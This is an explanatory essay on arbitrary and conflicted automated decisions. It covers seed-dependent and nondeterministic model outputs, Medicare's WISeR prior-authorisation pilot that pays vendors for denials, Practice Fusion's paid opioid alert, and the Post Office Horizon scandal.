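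The policy was more accurate overall than those starting models, but this may be partly because of the training data. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the researchers could include people who had already reoffended but not those who hadn't, because five years had not yet passed. Models trained on such records tend to overestimate risk, so lowering the scores corrects some of the error. Singh and Castillo argue that anyone building such a system faces this difficulty, because it takes years to learn who did not reoffend.

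### Fifty copies of a medical model

Disagreement between models can vary greatly from task to task. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models to classify abdominal scans, images of blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. In the main experiment, they trained 50 copies of each of four types of neural network for each kind of image. The copies learned from the same images in the same way and differed only in the random starting values of their last layer.

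Depending on the type of image and the network, at least one of the 50 copies gave a different result from the rest on anywhere from 1.2 per cent of images (blood cells) to 50 per cent (breast ultrasounds). Since one differing copy was enough to count, many of these patients would have got the same result from most of the copies. But a hospital normally uses only one copy, so it wouldn't know which patients could have got a different result from another.

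The researchers call the copies "equally valid" because, for nearly all of them, statistical tests couldn't show that the copy was worse than the best one. This is weaker evidence for the breast ultrasounds, where the test set had only 156 images and a statistical test can miss large differences. The accuracy of one network's copies varied by up to 16 percentage points. When the researchers used a different test, of whether two models make mistakes on the same images, it distinguished the best copy from most of the others in several combinations. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from copies that really were worse, although a developer with only those test images would have had trouble telling.

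Lockfisch and colleagues also compared smaller and larger networks. Where the larger network was more accurate, its copies agreed more. For breast ultrasounds, accuracy rose by 4.4 points, and the share of images on which all copies agreed rose by 12.8 points. Where accuracy barely changed, overall agreement barely changed either, but some patients who had got the same result from every small network got different results from the larger ones.

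The researchers propose running between two and ten copies on each image, accepting the result if all of them agree, and otherwise passing the image to a medical expert. In their tests, this made the accepted results more accurate and, for most kinds of image, more stable. The method doesn't catch mistakes that every copy makes. On some chest X-rays, all the copies gave the same wrong result, which the hospital would have accepted with no warning. The researchers didn't test whether experts would do better on the remaining images, or whether patients would benefit.

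### The same question to a language model

A large language model adds randomness when it runs. It writes a recommendation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a score for every possible next token. The software then normally uses sampling, which means it picks a token at random but favours those with high scores. An operator can switch sampling off, usually by setting a value called the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Even then, the same question often gets different answers.

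Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. A computer that kept only three significant digits would round 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice would still give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would then add 8 to 1,000 and round 1,008 to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of additions.

A language model can give the same question slightly different scores when the server is busy. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI developer Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to batching. To save time, a server processes several people's questions together, and the number of questions affects how it divides up the sums. The paper mostly rejects a common explanation, that the processor's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, because the calculations that language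 models use to produce text normally don't depend on which core finishes first.

A tiny difference in token scores usually changes nothing. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice. Thinking Machines asked the model Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with sampling off and got 80 different answers. They were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the company changed the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. The change made the system slower.

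An applicant's result could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment. An investigator can check for this by rerunning the file at both busy and quiet times, because repeated runs on an idle server may all agree. She can also use the self-consistency formula, counting runs instead of models.

These differences can affect conclusions as well as phrasing. In early 2025 Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which of two parties should win in each of 500 legal questions from real cases. With random sampling turned off, each model still sometimes favoured one party and sometimes the other when asked the same question again.

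A model's answer can also depend on wording and order, even if its arithmetic is consistent. Two caseworkers might describe the same facts in different words, or attach the same documents in a different order, and get different recommendations. In 2025, David Rozado asked 22 models to choose between pairs of CVs and found that they tended to prefer the candidate listed first. Also that year, Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues asked models whether the ordinary meaning of a legal text covered a given situation. Changing only the format of the question could lead a model to a very different conclusion.

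Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would contradict itself. None of the experiments involved a real court or employer either. But an operator can easily repeat the tests by taking a few hundred old cases, rewording them without changing the facts, swapping the order of the documents, and counting how many recommendations change.

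### Fixed seeds, votes and abstentions

The easiest way for operators to deal with arbitrary results is to fix the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Training again with the same data, software and seed should then produce the same model, provided the calculations are repeatable. This lets an auditor reproduce the decision about Ana and check that nobody altered the model afterwards.

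Fixing the random seed used in training doesn't make a model's decisions less arbitrary. If seed 41 produces a model that approves Ana and seed 42 produces an equally accurate one that refuses her, a lender that always uses 42 will refuse her every time. Retesting her file won't reveal that the refusal depends on a number that has nothing to do with her. To discover this, the lender has to change the seed and train again. A lender could also try many seeds and keep the one whose results it likes best, and the records for that seed alone would look proper.

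The lender can also train many models and average their scores or take a majority vote. This helps when most of the models agree. Suppose 70 per cent of the models the lender might have trained would approve Ana. A randomly chosen model would refuse her three times in ten, but a vote among 101 of them would almost never refuse her. If only 52 per cent would approve her, the vote would still refuse her about one time in three. Cooper and colleagues also point out that voting alone can't remove the arbitrariness when the models are evenly split. Voting also makes the decision harder to explain, because the lender has 101 sets of reasons.

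The remaining option is for the system to abstain when the models disagree too much. Cooper and colleagues used a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, which requires at least 87 of 101 models to agree. They tested this on old American census records, predicting which people had high incomes. Single models were wrong about 17 per cent of people. With abstention, the system was wrong about 8 per cent of the people for whom it gave a result. The models would have been wrong about nearly 40 per cent of the people it set aside.

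That is a good reason to set those people aside, but somebody still has to decide their cases. On the COMPAS records, random forests would have failed the 0.75 standard for almost half of the people. An operator that abstains whenever any competing model disagrees would set aside a share equal to the ambiguity. The system can also abstain more often for one group than another, as it did for men in the census data, although Cooper and colleagues rarely saw such differences elsewhere. An operator can set aside fewer people by combining several models into each voter before checking whether the voters agree, but in the census data this raised the error rate from 8 to 14 per cent.

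Giving the decision to a person may limit the effect of a model's arbitrariness even if the model never abstains. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) found that showing college admissions officers one of two similarly accurate scores had little effect on their decisions, though the two scores differed for over 70 per cent of applicants.

### When an arbitrary decision wrongs someone

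All these remedies are based on the assumption that arbitrary results should be corrected. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision by an employer or lender doesn't in itself wrong the person it affects.

They first consider three meanings of "arbitrary." If it means that no rule governed the decision, the complaint rarely fits an algorithm, which follows rules. If it means that the decision was unpredictable, applicants have a claim only in special cases, such as when an employer has announced its criteria and people have relied on them. The most plausible meaning is that the decision-maker used a method that served its own aims badly, as when a lender's program turns away good customers. But it would be strange for an applicant to complain that the lender owed it to her to pursue its own profits more efficiently.

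Creel and Hellman think that the principle of treating like cases alike doesn't justify the complaint. If the principle means applying one rule to everybody, an algorithm usually satisfies it. If it means that the rule should treat people alike when they are alike for the lender's purpose, a rule that violates it serves that purpose badly, which is the earlier complaint again. They accept that refusing someone because of her race wrongs her, but say the wrong is discrimination. Racial discrimination need not be arbitrary in their sense, because it can serve an employer's aims.

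Creel and Hellman's view changes when many institutions repeat the same exclusion. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only one qualified applicant in ten billion will be rejected by all ten. If they all use the same program, one in ten will be rejected everywhere. Those people lose access to a whole field of work. That harm is serious enough to need a justification, and an arbitrary program has none. A program that serves the employers' aims has some justification, though Creel and Hellman doubt that it is always enough. Competition between vendors may not help much, since different companies often train their programs on the same data.

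Lockfisch and colleagues reply that medicine is different, because patients arguably have a right to consistent, evidence-based treatment and to informed consent. It is hard for patients to consent meaningfully to a treatment if nobody tells them that an equally good model would have recommended another. This reply is consistent with Creel and Hellman's argument, since they discuss fields where nothing specifies the criteria and make an exception where some other right requires decisions not to be arbitrary. A benefits claimant can make a similar reply, because a statute usually specifies who qualifies and courts already forbid public agencies to act arbitrarily. A prisoner seeking release also has much more at stake than a customer who can try another bank.

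If Creel and Hellman are right about lending and hiring, some of the technical remedies could make matters worse. Lenders that train on similar data and each average hundreds of models will tend to refuse the same people. Creel and Hellman would rather disrupt this uniformity, including by adding some randomness to decisions. Then, if one lender's model wrongly refused Ana, another lender might accept her. That wouldn't help a benefits claimant, who has only one agency to apply to.

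## Operators and designers who gain from a wrong decision

A lender that makes errors at random can refuse Ana a loan she should have had, or approve one she can't repay. But if a company profits from only one kind of error, it may make that kind more often.

### The parts of a conflict

A conflict of interest exists when a person or company has a duty to decide impartially, or to build a system that does, but also has a stake in the result and enough discretion for that stake to influence it.

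A conflict of interest requires a stake in the outcome, a duty to be impartial and discretion over the decision. A car salesman has a stake in the sale, but nobody expects him to be impartial about his cars. A judge on a fixed salary has the duty and the discretion, but earns the same whatever the verdict. A clerk who got a bonus for every refused pension could do little harm if the only rule was that applicants had to be 66, because anyone can check a birth certificate.

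The stake can be something other than money. An official may have promised a minister savings, and a developer that validates its own tool has a reputation to protect. Even an honest reviewer who finds a borderline file difficult may choose the profitable answer more often than not without noticing.

The duty varies widely. A bank lending its own money may mostly decide in its own interest, within the limits of credit and discrimination law. An insurer that runs a disability plan for an employer's staff has agreed to decide on their behalf, and a company that reviews medical requests for the government has taken on a public task.

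### How a stake gets into a system

Unlike a judge, whose personal stake can affect him only when he decides a case, a software developer can design a program to favor his own interests years before it is used. The clerk who later uses the program may have nothing to gain.

A conflict of interest can enter through the model's training goal. A vendor could train one model to predict whether a medical request meets the coverage rules, and another to predict whether a refusal will stand. A refusal can stand because the patient is too ill to appeal, so the second model would learn to refuse people who are unlikely to appeal.

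The cut-off is easier to change. Suppose a model estimates the chance that each request meets the rules, and the vendor refuses any request that scores below 0.5. If the vendor raises the cut-off to 0.7, it also refuses requests that score between 0.5 and 0.7. If 100 requests fall in that range and the scores are accurate, between 50 and 70 of those patients qualify. An auditor who measured the model's AUC would find no change, because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks the requests.

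An operator also has to choose what the system does by default when a document is missing or nobody answers a letter. Michigan's unemployment software treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud, and the state then collected the penalties. Sometimes a harsh default is the only practical one, but an investigator can check whether the operator has ever chosen a default that cost it money.

After a program has run, managers can set targets for the staff who use its output. A UnitedHealth subsidiary reportedly expected staff to keep rehabilitation stays close to the forecasts of a program called nH Predict. An operator can also make appeals harder, as Idaho did when it abolished the stage at which staff could reconsider a disability budget.

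### What a wrong refusal earns

Suppose a vendor earns $1,000 for each denial that stands and loses $2,000 for each one that someone overturns. An approval earns it nothing. If a denial has a 10 per cent chance of being overturned, the vendor can expect to gain

0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $2,000 = $700

The patient's medical need affects the vendor's expected gain only if it changes the chance of a reversal, and that chance can be low even when the denial is plainly wrong. If 12 in 100 wrongly refused patients appeal and 10 of those 12 win, the vendor can expect to gain $700 from each wrong refusal.

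If the vendor gains G when a denial stands and loses L when it is reversed, and p is the chance of reversal, its expected gain per denial is (1 − p)G − pL. The vendor breaks even when p = G/(G + L), which is one-third here. With only a 10 per cent chance of reversal, the penalty would have to be $9,000, nine times the fee, before the vendor stopped making money on average from wrong denials.

Audits can also reduce the vendor's gain from wrong denials. Suppose auditors recheck a random quarter of all denials and reverse every wrong one, whether or not the patient has appealed. The chance that a wrong denial still stands after both appeal and audit is 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5 per cent, and the vendor's expected gain from it falls to $25.

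The calculation leaves out the cost of reviewing requests, the risk of losing the contract and the conscience of the people doing the work. It measures only a financial incentive, which a vendor can resist. Still, it shows that a penalty twice as large as the fee may deter very little, even though it sounds severe.

### The mayor's fee and the insurer's money

In the 1920s, some village mayors in Ohio could try people for breaking the state's alcohol laws. The mayor of North College Hill received $12 for convicting Ed Tumey of possessing liquor, and would have received nothing for acquitting him. Such fees brought the mayor about $100 a month on top of his salary, and the village kept part of the fines.

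In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It asked whether the arrangement might tempt an average person, sitting as judge, not to "hold the balance nice, clear and true" between the state and the accused, so Tumey did not have to prove that the mayor had given in. The state argued that the evidence clearly showed Tumey's guilt and that the mayor had imposed only the minimum fine. The Court held that Tumey was entitled to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him, so the process was flawed even if the verdict was right on the facts.

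*Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008) treated a conflict of interest differently. Wanda Glenn, who worked for the retailer Sears, had a severe heart condition. MetLife both decided who qualified under the company's disability plan and paid the benefits, so it saved money on every claim it refused. It paid her for two years and encouraged her to seek a federal disability pension, which she got by showing that she could not work. MetLife took much of the federal back payment as reimbursement, then stopped her benefits, saying she could do a desk job.

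The Supreme Court held that an insurer in this position has a conflict, and that judges should weigh it as one factor when they review a refusal. The conflict counts for more if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, and for less, perhaps almost nothing, if the insurer keeps its claims staff away from people concerned with its finances or penalises inaccurate decisions regardless of whom they benefit. In Glenn's case, MetLife had also emphasised a medical report that favoured refusal, played down others, and failed to give its own experts all the evidence. The Court upheld a ruling in her favour.

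The mayor in Tumey had to be replaced, while MetLife could go on deciding claims under closer scrutiny. Disqualification protects people who could never prove bias, but it requires someone else to take over, and it cancels correct decisions along with wrong ones. Ohio could easily find a judge whose pay didn't depend on fines. Disqualifying every insurer that both decides and pays claims would have disrupted a very common way of providing benefits. Weighing the conflict avoids that disruption, but it gives little help to a claimant who has no other evidence.

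American courts have not applied the strict rule to every official decision-maker. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed a labour official to impose fines that partly reimbursed his agency, because his role was closer to a prosecutor's than a judge's and the agency's gain was remote. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), it let private insurers appoint the officers who heard certain Medicare disputes. The insurers paid claims with federal money, so they had nothing to gain from a refusal.

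### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 or over and some younger people with disabilities. Traditional Medicare has required doctors to get advance permission for only a few services. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, expanded the practice in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington through a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction).

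WISeR covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS assigned each state to a technology company that uses AI in its reviews. A doctor can ask the company for approval beforehand, or treat the patient and let the company review the bill before Medicare pays it.

The companies earn money from denials and nothing from approvals. Under the formula in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), CMS takes the average amount Medicare spends in the region when a patient receives the service. It reduces that by the share of claims that Medicare's regular contractors were already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025, and pays the company 25 per cent of the remainder. If the average is $1,000 and the contractors were refusing 20 per cent, the company gets a quarter of $800, or $200. A poor quality score cuts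 this by at most 10 per cent, to $180.

The regular contractors have no such stake, because CMS pays them according to what their reviews cost, as the Senate record reproduced on congress.wiki (2026) explains. *CMS Payment Model Navigator*, a law firm's guide, says WISeR's method departs from prior-authorisation laws, which generally restrict payments that depend on coverage decisions.

If a doctor resubmits a request within 120 days and wins approval, or someone wins a formal appeal, the vendor loses its fee or has to pay it back. The formula adds no further fine for that denial, so it is milder than the $2,000 penalty in the earlier example. The reduction for poor quality is also small enough that a vendor would earn more, even with the lowest quality score, if careless reviewing increased its paid denials by more than a ninth.

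A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes, but a formal appeal is risky. To use Medicare's appeal system, she must first provide the treatment, submit the bill and have it denied. If the patient gives up and goes without treatment, the vendor keeps its fee.

The guide also exempts doctors from review for at least a year if they have made at least ten requests and the vendor has approved at least 90 per cent of them over an assessment period. This rewards careful doctors, but the vendor earns no fees on requests from exempt doctors, so approving nine of a doctor's ten requests instead of eight can cost it future income.

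CMS's own actuary warned that the vendors would have "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article by a campaigner against the programme. The warning is among the records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. EFF has published them online with an index covering the actuary's estimates, the agreements with all six vendors and the applications of 66 companies.

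### The government's reasons for WISeR

CMS has a serious case for checking doctors' decisions in advance. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so a doctor who requests an injection usually gains from giving it and has a conflict of interest too. Until 2026, hardly anyone checked her decision beforehand. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on services of little value in 2022. It also cites research that links as many as 6,700 early deaths to treatment by doctors later prosecuted for fraud or abuse.

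Skin substitutes are the clearest target. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that a government inspector warned of fraud after Medicare's spending on them rose by nearly 700 per cent in two years. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that they accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent in 2024 on the services included in WISeR. But KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* attributes most of that growth to higher prices, which prior authorisation does not directly affect. To deal with the prices, CMS has changed what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide.

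Earlier schemes give some reason for optimism. After Medicare began requiring permission for five hospital services, including eyelid surgery and botulinum injections, its half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million four years later, according to CMS. A similar scheme for routine ambulance journeys reduced spending without any sign of more emergencies, hospital stays or deaths. These health outcomes are better evidence than the fall in spending, because they help show whether patients needed the services they lost. However, CMS describes WISeR's payment method as novel, so these results support prior authorisation more than paying for denials.

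CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the safeguards. A licensed clinician must review a request before the vendor can refuse it, and a doctor who resubmits can ask to discuss the case with a clinician. The vendor is paid at most once per patient for a given service and bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission, so it has a reason to decide correctly the first time. CMS audits decisions and can withhold payments, demand a plan to correct failures or remove a vendor from the programme. A vendor's contract could run for six years, so removal would cost it far more than the fee for one denial.

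The safeguards' effect depends on how often CMS uses them, and they don't address a reviewer who sincerely applies the rules too strictly. Under *Glenn*, the best safeguard would be a penalty for inaccuracy that is equally large whether a vendor wrongly approves a request or wrongly refuses one. WISeR's accuracy score could work like this if CMS's auditors checked both approvals and refusals, but it can reduce the vendor's pay by only a tenth.

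### The pilot's first year

EFF obtained records showing that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report* gives an approval rate of 47 per cent for one Washington contractor up to 30 March.

The chief executive of Humata Health, Oklahoma's vendor, told reporters that its software gives an "immediate yes" in 88 per cent of cases where clinical data support approval. That figure can't be compared with the Washington figure because it excludes requests that Humata thought the data did not support.

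Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington, could not walk because of back pain when his doctor requested a steroid injection. Virtix took three weeks to refuse the request, and approval took another four. His wife said the clinic had told them that all its requests for this treatment under WISeR had been refused. In Oklahoma, a radiologist recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the vendor gave numbness as the reason for refusing the operation. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal that referred to the middle of the back.

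Some doctors suspect that AI invented these facts. Humata's chief executive said he had heard of no such errors, and vendors say people make the final decisions. In Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, an unnamed engineer at one vendor said the software works much like the text-analysis programs that insurers have used for decades. He blamed the glitches on companies having only six months to prepare.

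The records support what he said about the rush. Hanson's Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 patients or doctors were waiting for decision letters from Genzeon, some for 23 days instead of the required three. Zyter in Arizona had sent no decision letters at all. CMS told Virtix that it had received complaints about blank letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". After Innovaccer in Ohio twice missed the deadline for its online portal, CMS demanded a corrective-action plan and threatened to withhold payments. EFF reports that Virtix also had to submit a plan.

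Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews. Hanson points out that the letters don't show that anyone lost necessary care. Delay can still do harm, and in an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks for approval alone. The hospital association that ran the survey represents organisations that lose money when Medicare refuses to pay.

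Innovaccer's difficulties also produced errors in patients' favour, through automatic approvals that earned it nothing. CMS would not delay the launch, so a month beforehand Innovaccer told the agency that it would approve every request until its software was ready.

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the vendors, and that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect. The finding was about procedure and did not establish whether the vendors were deciding badly.

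The best evidence on WISeR's overall effect comes from a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the medical journal JAMA that October. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes how they compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after it. Steroid injections in the spine fell by 15 per cent more in the WISeR states than elsewhere, and the other targeted services by 19.5 per cent more. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that they found no significant change in services that did not need permission. This makes it less likely that something else in those states caused the fall.

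The study could not establish whether the lost treatments were wasteful or necessary, as Neprash herself said. It also can't separate the effect of paying for denials from the effect of requiring permission. A vendor on a fixed fee might have reduced treatment just as much, since some doctors will stop asking for permission when it becomes a nuisance.

Congress has not stopped WISeR. In June a House committee voted to bar CMS from spending money on it (The National Law Review, *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?*, 2026), but the spending bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal it. WISeR was still running in November 2026 under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December, and CMS plans to continue it until the end of 2031. A CMS planning document lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions.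 In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) call for stronger legal limits on the government's use of such systems.

### Alerts that an opioid maker paid for

In WISeR, the payment terms are public and the company with the financial stake makes the decision. A stake can be harder to find when it belongs to the company that designed the software.

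Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, supplied doctors with software for keeping patients' records. The software also displayed clinical alerts, which suggest a test or treatment based on a patient's file. In 2016 the company agreed to create an alert about pain in return for nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer, which news organisations identified as Purdue Pharma. The manufacturer's marketing staff helped design the alert. It prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and then offered treatment options that included long-acting opioids, in a way that did not follow accepted medical guidelines.

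The alert appeared about 230 million times before Practice Fusion withdrew it in 2019. In January 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, and admitted in the criminal case that it had sought and received illegal payments. Purdue pleaded guilty to federal charges later that year, including one that covered its payments to Practice Fusion.

The doctors made the final decisions, and the manufacturer had not paid them to use the alert. If a patient had asked whether her doctor had a financial interest in the prescription, the doctor could truthfully have said no. The alert would have looked like neutral medical advice to the doctor. An investigator would have had to ask who paid for the alert and who chose its wording to find the conflict.

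Prosecutors said that doctors who received the alerts prescribed long-acting opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Some of the difference could have come from the patients, since information in their files triggered the alerts. An opioid is also a reasonable treatment for many people in severe pain, so knowing about the payment isn't enough to tell which prescriptions were wrong.

### Do the errors favour the party with the stake?

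An investigator can test whether an operator's or designer's stake in the decisions matters by checking whether the system's errors tend to benefit that party. She draws a random sample of decisions, including approvals, and has independent experts judge the files without knowing what the system decided. If the errors come from carelessness or chance alone, there is no particular reason for them to benefit that party.

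The investigator should compare the error rates for patients who qualify for treatment and those who don't, rather than only count the errors. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients qualify and 100 do not, and that an unbiased vendor gets 5 per cent of each group wrong. It will wrongly refuse 45 patients and wrongly approve five. Nine-tenths of its errors save money, simply because more patients qualified. If the vendor instead wrongly refused 10 per cent of those who qualified and wrongly approved 2 per cent of those who didn't, she would have found a bias towards refusal.

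Appeals can't supply these rates, because nobody appeals against an approval. The same problem affects doctors' stories about WISeR. The refusals over numbness and the wrong part of the spine both favoured the vendors, but a doctor is unlikely to call a journalist about a request that a vendor wrongly approved. CMS's audits could provide better evidence if the agency published separate error rates for approvals and refusals.

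Decisions that tend to favor the operator can have an innocent cause. Medicare requires doctors to document that a patient qualifies, so even a reviewer with no financial stake would refuse some qualified patients whose files were incomplete. Testing whether the payment affects decisions requires changing it and keeping everything else the same. CMS could randomly send some of a vendor's requests to a separate team that uses the same software and rules but is paid a fixed fee, then compare the results.

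All six vendors work under the same payment formula, but one refused most of its requests and another planned to approve everything at first. The formula alone can't explain that difference, which may have come from the software, the mix of procedures, or how ready each company was.

One objection to treating a conflict of interest as a sign of error is that every operator has one, so every decision would be in doubt. A vendor on a fixed fee gains by spending as little time as possible on each file, a contractor that is reimbursed for its costs has little reason to hurry, and an agency can avoid complaints by approving everything.

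The objection is right that an incentive does not prove an error in a particular case, but incentives differ in size, and some reward accuracy. A bank that wrongly refuses Ana loses the interest she would have paid, so it has some reason to get her case right. A WISeR vendor that wrongly refuses a patient earns a fee unless someone reverses the decision. That is a good reason to audit the vendor more often than the bank, even before anyone has found a mistake. But to show that refusing Edgerly was wrong, someone still had to compare his medical records with Medicare's rules.

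## Owners who test and defend their own system

Michael Edgerly's clinic had its own records of his back pain, so it didn't depend on the vendor's files to show that he needed an injection. Many people who dispute an automated decision have no separate record. If a bank says Ana missed a payment in March, the main evidence is the bank's ledger. The bank also keeps the log of changes to the ledger, decides which tests to run on its software, and employs the engineer who would explain the results to a court. If the log or the tests showed a fault, the bank might have to refund other customers as well.

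This conflict of interest can exist even if the bank gained nothing from the original mistake. It weakens the other two signals because it affects the evidence about the decision. Ana needs the log to show that an input was false, and other customers' files to show that the bank treated an identical case differently. If the bank supplies both, it can leave out evidence against itself or never look for it.

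The bank's silence about faults is also weak evidence that there are none. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a system has a serious fault. If an independent tester who would find and report 90 per cent of such faults reports nothing, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. If the owner would report only 10 per cent of them and reports nothing, the chance is still about 47 per cent.

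### How Horizon kept the accounts

In 1999 Britain's Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Postmasters working under contract to the Post Office run most of these branches. The computer company Fujitsu supplied and maintained the system.

Horizon recorded counter transactions such as stamp sales, bill payments and benefit withdrawals. Mr Justice Fraser's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) explains that every four or five weeks, postmasters had to compare the cash and stock in the branch with the amounts Horizon had calculated. For example, a branch that started with £10,000 in cash, took in £30,000 and paid out £25,000 should have had £15,000 left. If Horizon had recorded a £1,000 receipt twice, it would have calculated £16,000 and shown a £1,000 shortfall, although no money was missing.

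At a Scottish branch in 2015, a screen stayed open after someone had recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash, and each further press of the Enter key recorded it again. Horizon counted £32,000, which made £24,000 appear to be missing. An earlier bug affected transfers between terminals in the same branch. A Fujitsu engineer wrote in February 2006 that it had "been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks".

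Fujitsu's staff could also insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the postmaster's knowledge, so a transaction recorded under a postmaster's name didn't prove that anyone in the branch had made it. The Post Office had publicly denied that Fujitsu had this remote access, and Fraser found that Fujitsu had tried to keep its extent from the court until shortly before the trial. The truth came out after Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence.

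### Creditor, investigator and prosecutor

When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office claimed the money from the postmaster. Its investigators questioned people it suspected of crimes, and its lawyers prosecuted them in England and Wales. After a conviction, it could ask the court to confiscate their assets, or sue them for the missing money and then try to bankrupt them. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, public prosecutors brought the cases, but they relied on the same data.

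Fujitsu supplied the data and the expert witnesses. Courts presumed that the computer had worked properly, so a postmaster who blamed Horizon had to find evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records. Many postmasters said the Post Office had told them that nobody else was having problems, which made it harder for them to compare their cases.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, after a jury convicted her of theft. She had blamed Horizon but couldn't identify the fault. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution. Before the trial, Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a newly found bug in the latest version of Horizon, but the defence never received the document describing it. Solicitors Journal argues that withholding information about Horizon's bugs denied postmasters a fair trial.

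In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of and had breached his duty as an expert witness. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that he had not understood that duty. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting people on Horizon evidence that autumn, but lawyers for those already convicted didn't learn of Clarke's advice until 2020.

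Horizon kept a detailed record called the audit data, but the Post Office often relied on simpler management reports instead. At a branch in Lepton, in Yorkshire, these reports suggested that the postmaster had cancelled a payment of about £80. He hired a forensic accountant, and Jenkins then checked the audit data and found that the postmaster hadn't cancelled it. If the postmaster had just paid the £80, as many people would have, the mistake would probably never have been discovered.

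Fujitsu charged the Post Office hundreds of pounds for each audit data request beyond a yearly allowance. Fraser found Post Office documents suggesting that the charge had discouraged some requests, but he didn't accept it as an excuse for suspending or dismissing postmasters without checking the best evidence.

In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a firm of independent forensic accountants. Their interim report the next year described defects that had affected 76 branches. The accountants later complained that the Post Office was withholding documents, and the Post Office ended their work in 2015.

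In July 2016, the chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a report on the £24,000 error after reading about it on a campaigner's blog. A senior colleague requested an urgent review, then told the staff to "stand down" the same day. That month the Post Office's board approved a strategy that described its IT as unfit for purpose. Meanwhile, the Post Office's solicitors told postmasters who were preparing to sue that its investigations had consistently pointed to human error or dishonesty.

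### The 2019 and 2021 judgments

About 555 people, most of them current or former postmasters, sued the Post Office together. Through the 2019 Horizon trial, their expert, Jason Coyne, got access to records that no postmaster could have assembled alone, including Fujitsu's reports of individual incidents and its log of known errors. The Post Office had earlier played down the importance of both. Coyne used them to trace specific bugs to specific incidents. The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, accepted that there had been 11 bugs, but argued mostly from Horizon's overall reliability that a bug was unlikely to have caused any particular shortfall.

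Horizon's overall reliability could not show whether a particular shortfall was real. If theft was rarer than false shortfalls, most accusations of theft would be mistaken even if nearly all of Horizon's balances were correct. The Post Office therefore needed to investigate each shortfall instead of relying on the system's average accuracy.

One witness, Adrees Latif, had trained other postmasters for the Post Office. He said he had moved £2,000 from one terminal to another and the money had disappeared from Horizon. The Post Office replied that this could not have happened if he had followed the correct steps. Fraser believed Latif and described the Post Office's approach as "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat".

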